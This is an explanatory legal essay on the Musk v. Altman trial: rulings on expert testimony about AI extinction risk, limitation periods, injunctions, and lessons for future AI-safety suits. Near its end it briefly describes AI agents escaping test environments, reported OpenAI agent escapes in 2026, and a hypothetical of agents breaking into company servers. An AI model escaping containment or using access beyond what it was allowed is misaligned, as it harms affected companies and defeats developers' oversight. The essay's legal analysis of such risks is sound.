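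Several witnesses described how OpenAI's nonprofit board had struggled to supervise Altman. Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among those who spoke of concerns about his truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's side also used testimony from Sutskever and former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati to challenge Altman's credibility.

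The jury watched parts of McCauley's video deposition on 7 May. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she accused Altman of lying and resisting oversight, and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. She also said doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board had any meaningful control over the business, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Her testimony matters for any developer that asks the public to rely on its board, because a board can't act on a risk that its chief executive hides.

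Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified the same day about OpenAI's safety staff. She had worked on its AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She said OpenAI became less focused on research and more on products during her time there. She also said it dissolved her team and the Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. She left at the end of 2024. She thought it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission without that kind of work.

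David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, gave the testimony that best showed how to use safety evidence. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Molo still had to prove that the conduct had happened, but he did not have to prove that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, so he needed no expert on the future of AI. When Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he didn't need to in order to describe a board's responsibilities.

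In her pretrial rulings, Gonzalez Rogers let the parties keep little secret. She allowed Musk to redact one sentence from a batch of filings and sealed parts of an expert's deposition about his family litigation. She put off a decision on competitively sensitive details in another deposition and told the lawyers to negotiate over Microsoft's proprietary documents. These disputes involved private or commercial information, but a suit over a model's dangerous abilities would raise a harder question, because the best evidence of those abilities might also teach people how to cause harm.

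### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Discovery also reaches people outside the dispute. OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, a nonprofit that had criticised its restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reported that, according to the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, the subpoena demanded all communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other civil society groups. Johnston suspected that OpenAI had timed the demand to coincide with the attorneys general's decisions on the restructuring. Other critics, including the AI policy group Encode, also received subpoenas.

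Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas in October 2025. He said that several organisations had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, so OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working with him. That is a fair question, because secret funding from a competitor would be evidence of the competitor's motives. But a list of donors and any messages exchanged with Musk's side would have answered most of it, and Johnston says OpenAI asked for far more.

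A small group has to pay a lawyer even to object, and former employees may stop talking to it if they expect OpenAI to read their messages. The group can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the subpoena. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), which concerned California's ban on same-sex marriage, a federal appeals court protected a campaign's internal messages because revealing them could discourage people from taking part in politics. Critics of AI developers could make the same argument, though it would give less protection to their emails to reporters or officials. Anyone planning a safety suit should warn allies early that the defendant may seek their files.

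### The rules for expert opinions

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the judge to keep unreliable expert testimony from the jury. The side offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert is qualified, the opinion would help the jury, and the opinion rests on enough facts and a reliable method, properly applied.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether an expert's method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether the field accepts it. The court later allowed judges to apply these considerations flexibly to experts who rely on experience. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), it also held that a judge may exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own word.

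These tests don't rule out testimony about events that have never happened. An engineer can testify that an intact dam may fail, because she can measure the concrete and knows how other dams have behaved. An expert on extinction risk from AI has some measurements of today's systems but no comparable past cases, which makes a numerical estimate especially hard to defend.

Even a reliable opinion may not reach the jury, because Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Prejudice is unfair if it tempts jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as fear. OpenAI's lawyer argued at a hearing on 13 March 2026 that talk of extinction might make jurors worry about themselves and their families, Local News Matters reported. A frightened juror might want to punish OpenAI for building AI at all,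 whether or not it had misused charitable assets.

### Pretrial Order No. 2

Musk's expert on AI was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him altogether, and according to The Decoder its motion called him a "prominent AI doomer" with "alarmist" views. Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Russell, who had studied AI for nearly fifty years, was qualified to testify. She then considered the four opinions in his report.

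| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted | Directly related to Musk's theory of the case |
| Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Admitted | Directly related to Musk's theory; not unfairly prejudicial, since Musk has his own for-profit AI company |
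| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Admitted | Russell's experience and the scale of private investment supported it |
| If nobody adequately addresses the risks of AI, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | It relied on other people's extinction probabilities, which Russell did not adopt |

OpenAI had objected that Russell offered no opinion on its safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers thought his general opinions could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had breached its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. That is a fairly generous view of relevance. If AI is risky and competition tempts developers to take risks, a promise to put the mission before profit matters more.

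Other parts of the order limited what jurors heard about safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Musk wanted to keep this from the jury, arguing that the attorneys general had applied different legal standards. Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses say that they had negotiated with both offices, but not what the negotiations covered or what the offices decided. She excluded press releases about the decisions as hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. She also excluded Delaware's letter of non-objection and OpenAI's agreement with California, which provides that it has no effect on other cases. No one from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have questioned anyone about the decisions.

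She also stopped OpenAI from telling the jury that the law firm WilmerHale had independently investigated Altman's dismissal. OpenAI had announced in March 2024 that WilmerHale found the board did not fire him over product safety. Both rulings kept out evidence useful to OpenAI. Jurors who learned of the attorneys general's decisions might have assumed that two public officials had cleared the company, although neither had decided Musk's claims.

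Gonzalez Rogers excluded some of Musk's evidence as hearsay. She barred testimony that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal, but allowed questions about an *Economist* article on AI regulation that Toner and McCauley had written. She also excluded posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he was leaving. The date and description fit Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment Team and wrote that day that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". To get such a complaint before a jury, a plaintiff usually has to call the person who made it.

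### One to three percent a year

At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, Local News Matters reported. Musk's lawyers said that Russell cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that there was a risk, and they did not defend a figure.

If the risk is p in each year, and the same every year, the risk over ten years is

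1 − (1 − p)^10

The lawyer's figures give a roughly 10 to 26 percent chance that the catastrophe happens within the decade, since 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6% for p = 1% and 1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26.3% for p = 3%.

Gonzalez Rogers excluded the opinion because Russell was passing on other people's probabilities. OpenAI said he had not analysed them himself, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. An expert can use other people's work to form an opinion, but can't simply pass their statements on to the jury, because the other side can't cross-examine those people. Jurors would probably have found either probability alarming, but her objection would have applied equally to an estimate of one in a million. She added that, to the extent that Russell's opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as proof.

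The same order shows that she was willing to admit a very rough estimate. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. The defendants objected that he had cherry-picked his factors and used no accepted method. Gonzalez Rogers let him testify because he had explained how he arrived at his range, using Musk's share of the early funding and the stake the founders had proposed for him in 2017, among other things. Jurors could decide whether to believe it. Wazzan's range could easily be wrong, but he had worked it out himself, and the defendants could question him about every step.

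Russell probably could not have defended a figure in the same way. In his deposition on 2 December 2025, OpenAI's side asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he answered that it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He mentioned the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 25 percent and said that, as far as he knew, it was just Acemoglu's best guess.

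But Russell also made an argument that doesn't depend on knowing the true risk. He thought humanity would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and he had heard nothing from developers or other experts to suggest that the risk was that low. (A risk of 1 percent a year would be a million times higher.) Similarly, a building inspector can refuse to approve a tower because the owner hasn't shown that it meets the code, without calculating the odds that it will fall. A judge might still object that there is no such code for extinction risk, and that how much risk is acceptable is a question of values on which a computer scientist has no special authority. Even so, Musk's lawyers would have had a better chance with this argument than with probability estimates borrowed from others.

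### What the jury heard

The order left some doubt about whether Russell could mention catastrophe without giving a number. Gonzalez Rogers excluded his whole opinion, although the opinion as she quoted it contained no number and her reasons were all about numbers. On 30 April Molo brought a slide to court that referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. He argued that she had barred only numerical estimates, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI objected, and she ruled that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

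Molo protested that it was ironic for OpenAI to present itself as devoted to AI safety while keeping the jury from hearing about extinction. "We all could die," he told the judge, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. She answered that she believed he believed it. NTD reported that she would let Russell testify to the risks she had found credible, and did not want anyone to exploit the issue in her courtroom.

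The judge had restricted OpenAI's lawyers the day before. Musk had testified about how for-profit and nonprofit motives differ, which gave the lawyers grounds to ask about his own company's safety record. She allowed limited questions but excluded safety details about specific products, Lopatto and Robertson reported. The jury therefore heard nothing detailed about Grok's antisemitic posts.

Russell testified on 4 May. ABC News reported that he described dangers including discrimination, job losses, misinformation and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. When he turned to AI taking jobs on a large scale, OpenAI's lawyer objected that he was speculating, according to the courtroom update *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026). Russell also came close to the subject the judge had excluded when he told the jury that the first company to build AGI would have a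 large and growing lead, and that this "winner take all" struggle itself threatened humanity.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* reported that OpenAI's lawyers established on cross-examination that Russell had not evaluated the company's corporate structure or its specific safety policies. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) observed that he could explain why a race makes caution harder, but not which OpenAI decision had broken a promise. This damaged his testimony more than the ban on discussing extinction did. Musk might have had him read OpenAI's safety documents as part of his paid work, for which Wang reported he charged $5,000 an hour, or about $250,000 in total.

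Jurors did hear about extinction, but from Musk, who told them on 28 April that AI "could kill us all" and mentioned *The Terminator* (Fortune, 2026). He also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, according to ABC News. As a founder, he could describe the fears behind OpenAI's mission, but jurors may have taken his account as proof that the fears were justified.

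OpenAI's lawyers then questioned how much Musk cared about safety. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that they confronted him for calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", and that he admitted he didn't know what safety cards were, although xAI publishes them. The jury heard the case for taking extinction seriously from a competitor with little credibility on the subject, while the researcher who could have explained it carefully had to avoid it.

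### Building a stronger expert opinion

An expert in a future case could avoid most of Russell's difficulties by studying the defendant. Developers now publish safety frameworks that list the tests and safeguards they promise to apply. They also publish reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model, and a plaintiff could obtain the internal results behind these reports in discovery. Comparing what the developer promised with what it did would be a more ordinary task for the expert than forecasting humanity's future.

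Incident records would let the expert give a number and defend it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's logs cover 12,000 test runs of an AI agent, and that the agent left its test environment in six of them. If the developer plans another 100,000 similar runs, the expert would expect about 50 more escapes at that rate of 1 in 2,000. Six events are too few for a precise estimate, so a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 18 to 109 escapes. The expert can explain each step, and the developer can challenge the estimate, for instance by showing that it has since fixed the fault.

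Getting from an escape to a catastrophe takes more evidence. The expert would need to multiply at least three probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(escape) × P(nobody stops the agent, once it escapes) × P(it causes a catastrophe, if nobody stops it)

An expert can use logs to help estimate how often agents escape. Reports on the OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 might show how long a developer takes to notice and stop an agent. But no incident yet provides a basis for estimating how likely an uncontained agent is to cause a catastrophe, and guessing would discredit the expert's careful work on the other estimates. The expert should leave that probability out, and the plaintiff should choose a claim that doesn't require it.

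A developer's own statements are especially useful because hearsay rules don't prevent an opponent from using them against it. Someone suing Anthropic could offer the warning of existential risk in its registration statement as evidence. In 2023, Altman and Russell signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The plaintiff needs another basis for using statements by anyone other than the defendant. Rule 703 lets experts rely on reports that the jury may not see, if other experts in the field would reasonably do so, but it usually doesn't let them read those reports to the jury.

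Rule 407 bars a plaintiff from proving negligence with safety improvements that the developer made after an accident, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Many courts still admit a report on what went wrong, as long as the plaintiff leaves out the repairs that followed. Experts should therefore base their opinions on the developer's warnings and tests from before the accident, which are also better evidence of what the developer knew.

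### Was the ruling right?

Gonzalez Rogers had good reasons to keep the extinction probabilities out. Russell would not endorse them, and the charity claim did not depend on them. Musk and OpenAI each had only 24 hours to present their cases, which left little time for experts to argue about extinction. She was also consistent, since she refused to hold a "mini-trial" on the attorneys general's negotiations or the WilmerHale investigation, though both would have helped OpenAI.

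The wider ban of 30 April is harder to justify. Russell could have told jurors in one sentence, without any numbers, that many AI researchers share the founders' fear of a catastrophe, to show that the mission was serious. The judge could have instructed them not to decide the case on whether the fear was correct. The jurors had already heard Musk say that AI could kill everyone, so Russell would hardly have introduced a new fear.

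The risk of unfair prejudice was also lower than in most jury trials. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) noted that the jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could adopt or reject its verdict. If fear had swayed the jurors, she could have corrected the result. But an advisory verdict is of little use to a judge who suspects that the jurors reached it out of fear.

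On balance, the judge was right about the numbers but too strict about the word "catastrophe". Her strictness probably didn't change the outcome, because the jury rejected Musk's claims as too late, and Russell's testimony about extinction could not have shown when Musk learned what OpenAI was doing.

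## Suing in time and reaching a ruling

A limitation period is the time within which a plaintiff must file a claim. Once it ends, the defendant can defeat even a strong claim. The usual justification is that memories fade, documents disappear, and people need to plan without fear of old disputes.

The clock normally starts when the plaintiff suffers the harm. Because that would be unfair to someone who couldn't have known about it, California courts often apply the discovery rule, which starts the clock only when the plaintiff learns of the wrong or has reason to suspect it. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman believed by 1978 that somebody had wronged her by selling a drug her mother took during pregnancy, but she didn't know which company had made it. She sued in 1981, after another ruling had made such cases easier to win. The California Supreme Court held that she was too late because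 she should have started investigating when she first became suspicious.

The main claims in AI disputes have different periods:

| Claim | Period | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, under federal or California law | 3 years | When the owner discovers the misappropriation, or should have |
| Breach of charitable trust, in *Musk v. Altman* | 3 years | When the plaintiff knows of the breach, or should |
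| Unjust enrichment, in *Musk v. Altman* | 2 years | Same |
| Breach of duty by Delaware directors | Usually 3 years | When the breach happens, or later if the directors hid it |
| Securities fraud under Rule 10b-5 | 2 years | When investors discover the facts, or should have; never more than 5 years after the violation |
| False registration statement under section 11 | 1 year | When investors discover the error, or should have; never more than 3 years after the offering |
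| Negligence causing personal injury, in California | 2 years | When the victim is injured, or later if the victim had no reason to suspect a wrong |

The absolute time limits in securities law matter for AI safety because investors may not discover that a statement about a safeguard was false until the safeguard fails. If investors learned in 2030 that the registration statement for Anthropic's November 2026 offering had misdescribed a safeguard, they would be too late to sue under section 11.

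### What Musk knew, and when

Musk filed his federal complaint on 5 August 2024 and an amended one on 14 November, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) noted in an early order. The amended complaint added Microsoft as a defendant. Counting back from those dates gives a separate cut-off for each claim, and International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported the same months.

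| Claim | Filed | Period | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

A claim was late if Musk knew of the wrong, or had reason to suspect it, before the cut-off for that claim. His state suit of February 2024 didn't make the cut-offs earlier, because he had withdrawn it. Counting from that suit would have moved the first two cut-offs back by only about five months.

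OpenAI could point to several warnings before August 2021. According to the January 2026 order published by FindLaw, Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for the for-profit company on 31 August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement on 6 March 2019. Musk did not reply to either. When OpenAI announced the company on 11 March, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, more than ten months before the earliest cut-off, Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk then wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

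The Ringer (2026) reported that Musk testified to understanding what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), he said he realised that Altman and Brockman had breached the trust only when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal in late 2022. If the jury had accepted that date, both of his claims against OpenAI would have been filed in time.

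Musk's best argument was that knowing about a for-profit arm is different from knowing about a breach. The judge had found no evidence that Altman told him about the size of the profit cap or the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets to the new company. But the discovery rule requires a suspicious plaintiff to ask questions, and Musk was plainly suspicious when he publicly called the charity "captured." He was also well placed to ask, since he had been one of its chairs and Altman was still sending him drafts. A plaintiff who says he lost trust gradually also risks having his claim ruled late, because the limitations period can start well before he feels certain.

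The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the cut-off, Law360 reported. This argument didn't depend on Musk's state of mind. If it was true, he couldn't easily use the 2023 deal to restart the limitations period, because none of his money was left to misuse by then.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

In *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to hold a short, separate trial on timing and left the jury to decide whether each claim was filed in time. The public therefore heard three weeks of evidence about OpenAI, most of which had no bearing on timing, the question that decided the case. According to Law360, jurors also sent in questions about AI safety, but the judge refused to let the lawyers respond.

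The nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours, Michigan Public (2026) reported. They had 17 pages of instructions, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), but the verdict form, which both sides had agreed to, put timing first. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors answered "yes" when asked whether the limitation period barred the charitable trust claim, then went straight to unjust enrichment, as the form instructed. They answered "yes" again and, under the form's instructions, skipped everything else. They therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises, whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him.

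Some press accounts went further than the jury's answers, which, as Chakraborty described them, contain no date and no finding on the merits. Law360 wrote that the jury "cleared" OpenAI of breaching the trust. Gold and Delouya reported a finding that Musk was aware of the conduct as early as 2021, while FindLaw's article on the verdict put his knowledge before 2021.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict at once and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". A written order on 20 May (docket no. 580) formally adopted the verdict, according to Mondaq. No judge or jury has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, doubted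 that a court ever will.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the judge had granted a licence to loot charities "if you can keep the looting quiet for a few years". He is right that the merits are undecided, but wrong about secrecy. The discovery rule exists to protect plaintiffs from wrongdoers who keep quiet, and Musk lost because the jury and judge thought he had known enough to act sooner.

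The jurors never ruled on Musk's motives, so OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, was wrong to say the verdict confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". But Musk's timing does invite that suspicion, because he filed his first suit only after founding xAI.

### Has Musk appealed?

Musk and his lawyer said they would appeal, but he hadn't filed a notice of appeal by August 2026, according to Mondaq. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), published on 26 November, reported only that he had said he would appeal. The appeal that International Business Times described in the summer was in xAI's trade-secret case, so Judge Lin's dismissal of that suit may not be final.

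Musk hasn't appealed, but he still may. A party can normally appeal only from a final judgment, and the Oakland case isn't over. Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge enter final judgment on some claims early if there is "no just reason for delay". Musk asked for such a judgment on 19 May, arguing that the charity claims were separate enough from the competition claims. Gonzalez Rogers had not granted it when Mondaq wrote. Without it, he would ordinarily have to wait until the rest of the case ends. Anyone relying on the verdict can check for a Rule 54(b) judgment or a notice of appeal on the dockets of the Oakland court and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

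The rest of the case could take a long time:

- **Musk's and xAI's claims.** The competition and false-advertising claims remain. In June the plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint, despite the judge's doubts.
- **OpenAI's counterclaims.** OpenAI (2025) first filed these in April of that year. They accuse Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with its business prospects, partly through a $97.4 billion takeover bid that OpenAI called a sham. Musk and xAI denied the main allegations on 10 August 2026.
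- **Mediation.** On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate. His remit covers the competition claims, the counterclaims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

That wording seems broad enough to include the charity claims, so a settlement could end Musk's chance of an appeal on them. The talks are confidential, and Proctor will tell the court only whether they took place and whether they succeeded. If they fail, he will become a special master, who helps the judge manage the case, and will work mainly on the competition claims.

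If Musk appeals, he will probably struggle. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested this, because when Musk learned of the alleged wrong is a question of fact. Appeal courts accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. They review legal questions afresh, so Musk would do better to argue that the judge applied the wrong test for when the limitations period starts. He would have little basis for objecting that the form put timing first, since his own lawyers agreed to it.

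### Too early or too late

An organisation that changes gradually may never do anything that obviously calls for a lawsuit. If Musk had sued in March 2019, OpenAI would have replied that the nonprofit still controlled the new company, that investors' profits were capped, and that nobody had lost anything. A judge might well have called the suit speculative. By 2024 he had much better evidence, but the jury found that he had waited too long.

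How harsh this was depends on when the limitation period began. If it began with the announcement of March 2019, the three years ran out in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If it began with Musk's remark about Microsoft in September 2020, he had until September 2023 to bring the charitable trust claim, eight months after the $10 billion Microsoft investment that he said had opened his eyes. On the second view, he missed a reasonable chance to sue with strong evidence.

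The same problem could affect a promise about safety. Suppose an AI developer promises a donor that outsiders will test each model for six months before release. It allows five months for the next model, then four, then two, and gives a plausible reason each time. The donor will look petty if she sues over the first cut, but if she waits until testing has almost stopped, the developer will argue that she knew about the trend years ago and sued too late.

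California law partly solves this donor's problem. In *Aryeh v. Canon* (2013), a customer said a copier company had overcharged him month after month. The state's Supreme Court held that each inflated bill could start its own limitation period, so he could sue over the recent bills even if it was too late to sue over the older ones. A promise to test every model would probably work the same way, because each inadequate test would be a new breach, whereas an organisation is more likely to break a promise to remain a nonprofit only once, when it restructures. Donors who want a duty they can enforce for decades would therefore do better to ask for one that the organisation must perform repeatedly.

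A plaintiff who isn't ready to sue can ask the developer to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline for suing while they negotiate. The developer may agree if the alternative is an immediate lawsuit. She should also put her questions in writing. Honest answers will give her evidence, and false ones may prevent the developer from arguing that she sued too late, if she reasonably relied on them. Ignoring the drafts she receives, as Musk did, is among the worst things she can do.

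### More time for attorneys general

State attorneys general often have longer to sue. Under section 12596 of California's Government Code, the attorney general has ten years after a claim arises to sue to enforce a charitable trust. A claim that arose when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019 could be brought until March 2029, and one based on the October 2025 restructuring until October 2035. Many states also follow an old common-law rule that filing deadlines don't bind the state unless a statute says so. Anyone relying on that rule in Delaware would need to check how the courts there apply it.

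On 14 April 2025, Musk received the California attorney general's refusal to let him sue as a relator, and OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) put that refusal before the court. A suit in the state's name might have given him the ten-year limit as well as a safer right to sue.

Attorneys general have longer to sue than donors, so they can wait to see what a restructuring does in practice and are better placed to deal with gradual change. Peter Molk, a law professor quoted in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead* (Metz and Rocha), thought public anger over the trial might give attorneys general a reason to look at OpenAI's structure again. But the California and Delaware offices helped negotiate that structure and would have to explain why they had changed their minds. New evidence that OpenAI had broken its commitments would be a much better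 reason than public anger.

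## Obtaining an order or agreement that changes a company's conduct

A plaintiff who sues in time and proves every element still gets only what a judge is willing to order, which is usually money. Musk asked for court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, one before the trial and others at the end of it, and got none of them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more success without suing, because they had the power to object to OpenAI's restructuring and OpenAI wanted to avoid an objection.

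### Stopping a company before trial

A preliminary injunction is a court order that restrains a party before trial. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff must show four things:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which money can't make good later, if the judge does nothing;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an order;
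- an order would be in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off southern California because it can injure whales. The lower courts had asked only whether irreparable harm was possible. The Supreme Court called that test too lenient and lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged. It also held that the public interest in a well-trained Navy outweighed the harm to the whales, and an AI developer with defence contracts would surely cite that holding.

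The requirement of likely harm is a serious obstacle for anyone worried about extinction. OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Stuart Russell an estimate of 1 to 3 percent a year for an existential catastrophe. If the trial is 18 months away, the chance of a catastrophe before it starts is

1 − 0.99^1.5 ≈ 1.5% at the lower figure, and 1 − 0.97^1.5 ≈ 4.5% at the higher one.

Neither is likely, and both figures include catastrophes caused by developers the plaintiff hasn't sued. Under Learned Hand's formula for negligence, an enormous loss can make up for a small probability, but the injunction test requires a minimum probability however large the loss. Judges in the western states use a "sliding scale", which lets a plaintiff with a weaker case get an order if the hardship falls much more heavily on its side, but they still require irreparable harm to be likely.

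Requiring proof that harm is likely is a poor rule when the harm would be irreversible, because by the time it is likely, an order may come too late. But if a tiny chance of an infinite loss were enough, anyone could stop almost any technology by describing a sufficiently bad disaster. Judges have no reliable way to tell credible descriptions from the rest, so they have reason to keep requiring that harm be likely.

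A plaintiff would therefore do better to rely on a smaller harm that is likely to happen soon. If a developer's agents have broken into a company's servers three times this year and the developer is still running the same tests, a fourth break-in before trial is quite likely. The company would also have to show that money couldn't repair the damage, perhaps because the agents had copied its customers' private code.

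To get an order in federal court, a private plaintiff normally has to post security, from which the defendant can recover its losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. Delaying a leading AI model could cause billions of dollars in losses, although judges may set the security lower. The order must also describe in reasonable detail what the defendant may not do, so a judge could tell a developer to keep certain test machines off the internet, but not just to build AI safely.

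### The order of March 2025

Musk, Zilis and xAI asked for a preliminary injunction while OpenAI was still planning to become an ordinary for-profit business. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four of their requests in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, dated 4 March 2025.

Three of the requests failed for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's mission. xAI wanted to stop OpenAI from telling investors not to fund its rivals, but its main evidence was three newspaper articles, and it couldn't produce a statement from any investor. xAI had also raised over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, which made irreparable harm hard to believe. The plaintiffs also complained that OpenAI and Microsoft shared board members, but those members had left OpenAI's board months before the amended complaint raised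 the issue. The request concerning self-dealing failed because Musk and Zilis had no right to sue over it.

The remaining request was to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit or transferring its important assets. The judge found Musk's emails with Altman "highly suggestive" of a charitable trust, but OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit. She called his chance of winning "a toss-up" and held that this wasn't enough to grant the request.

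She was more favourable to Musk on the other parts of the test. If a trust existed, she wrote, the balance of hardship would favour him, since Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. Preventing a breach would also be in the public interest, given the purposes in OpenAI's certificates of incorporation.

Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing the month before, the judge had called it a "stretch" to claim irreparable harm to Musk and described the case as "billionaires vs. billionaires". The harm she accepted in the order was to taxpayers. Because gifts to a charity are tax-deductible, the public partly pays for whatever the charity builds. She agreed that using this money to fund a conversion to a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm". Musk's lawyers had accepted that description of their argument. Her reasoning about harm would apply equally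 to a charity that had nothing to do with AI.

The ruling is open to criticism on its own terms. A toss-up looks much like the "serious questions" that can suffice under the sliding scale, and the judge had said that irreparable harm and the public interest would favor Musk if he was right about the trust. She treated those points as depending on the trust, so uncertainty about it weakened them too. But an order would have harmed OpenAI, which said it would "debilitate" its business. The judge also noted that Musk's takeover bid of February 2025 undermined his claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm.

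The judge offered an early trial instead. Because of the public interest and the potential harm from an unlawful conversion, she was prepared to try the charity claim in autumn 2025, perhaps with the contract claims, if the parties put everything else on hold. She thought the whole case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), interpreted the order to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence.

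The trial began in late April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its restructuring. If Musk had won, he would have had to ask the judge to undo the restructuring even though new investors already held shares in the company.

### What a win at trial would have changed

Musk's lawyers estimated the defendants' wrongful gains at $79 billion to $134 billion. By the trial, he wanted the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring.

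Repayment would have moved money from OpenAI's business to its nonprofit, which would not itself have changed how anyone tests a model. The nonprofit already held a stake in the business worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose reports come from lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring. It makes grants in "AI resilience", among other fields, so some of the money might have paid for safety research. The business would have had less to spend on computing power, which might have slowed it down, but its competitors would have carried on.

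A court order removing Altman and Brockman might have affected safety more, particularly if the former directors were right that Altman had kept things from them. But the board that supported him would have chosen his successor, who would have faced the same investors and competitors. The court also couldn't have made the staff work for somebody more cautious, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave when the directors fired Altman in 2023.

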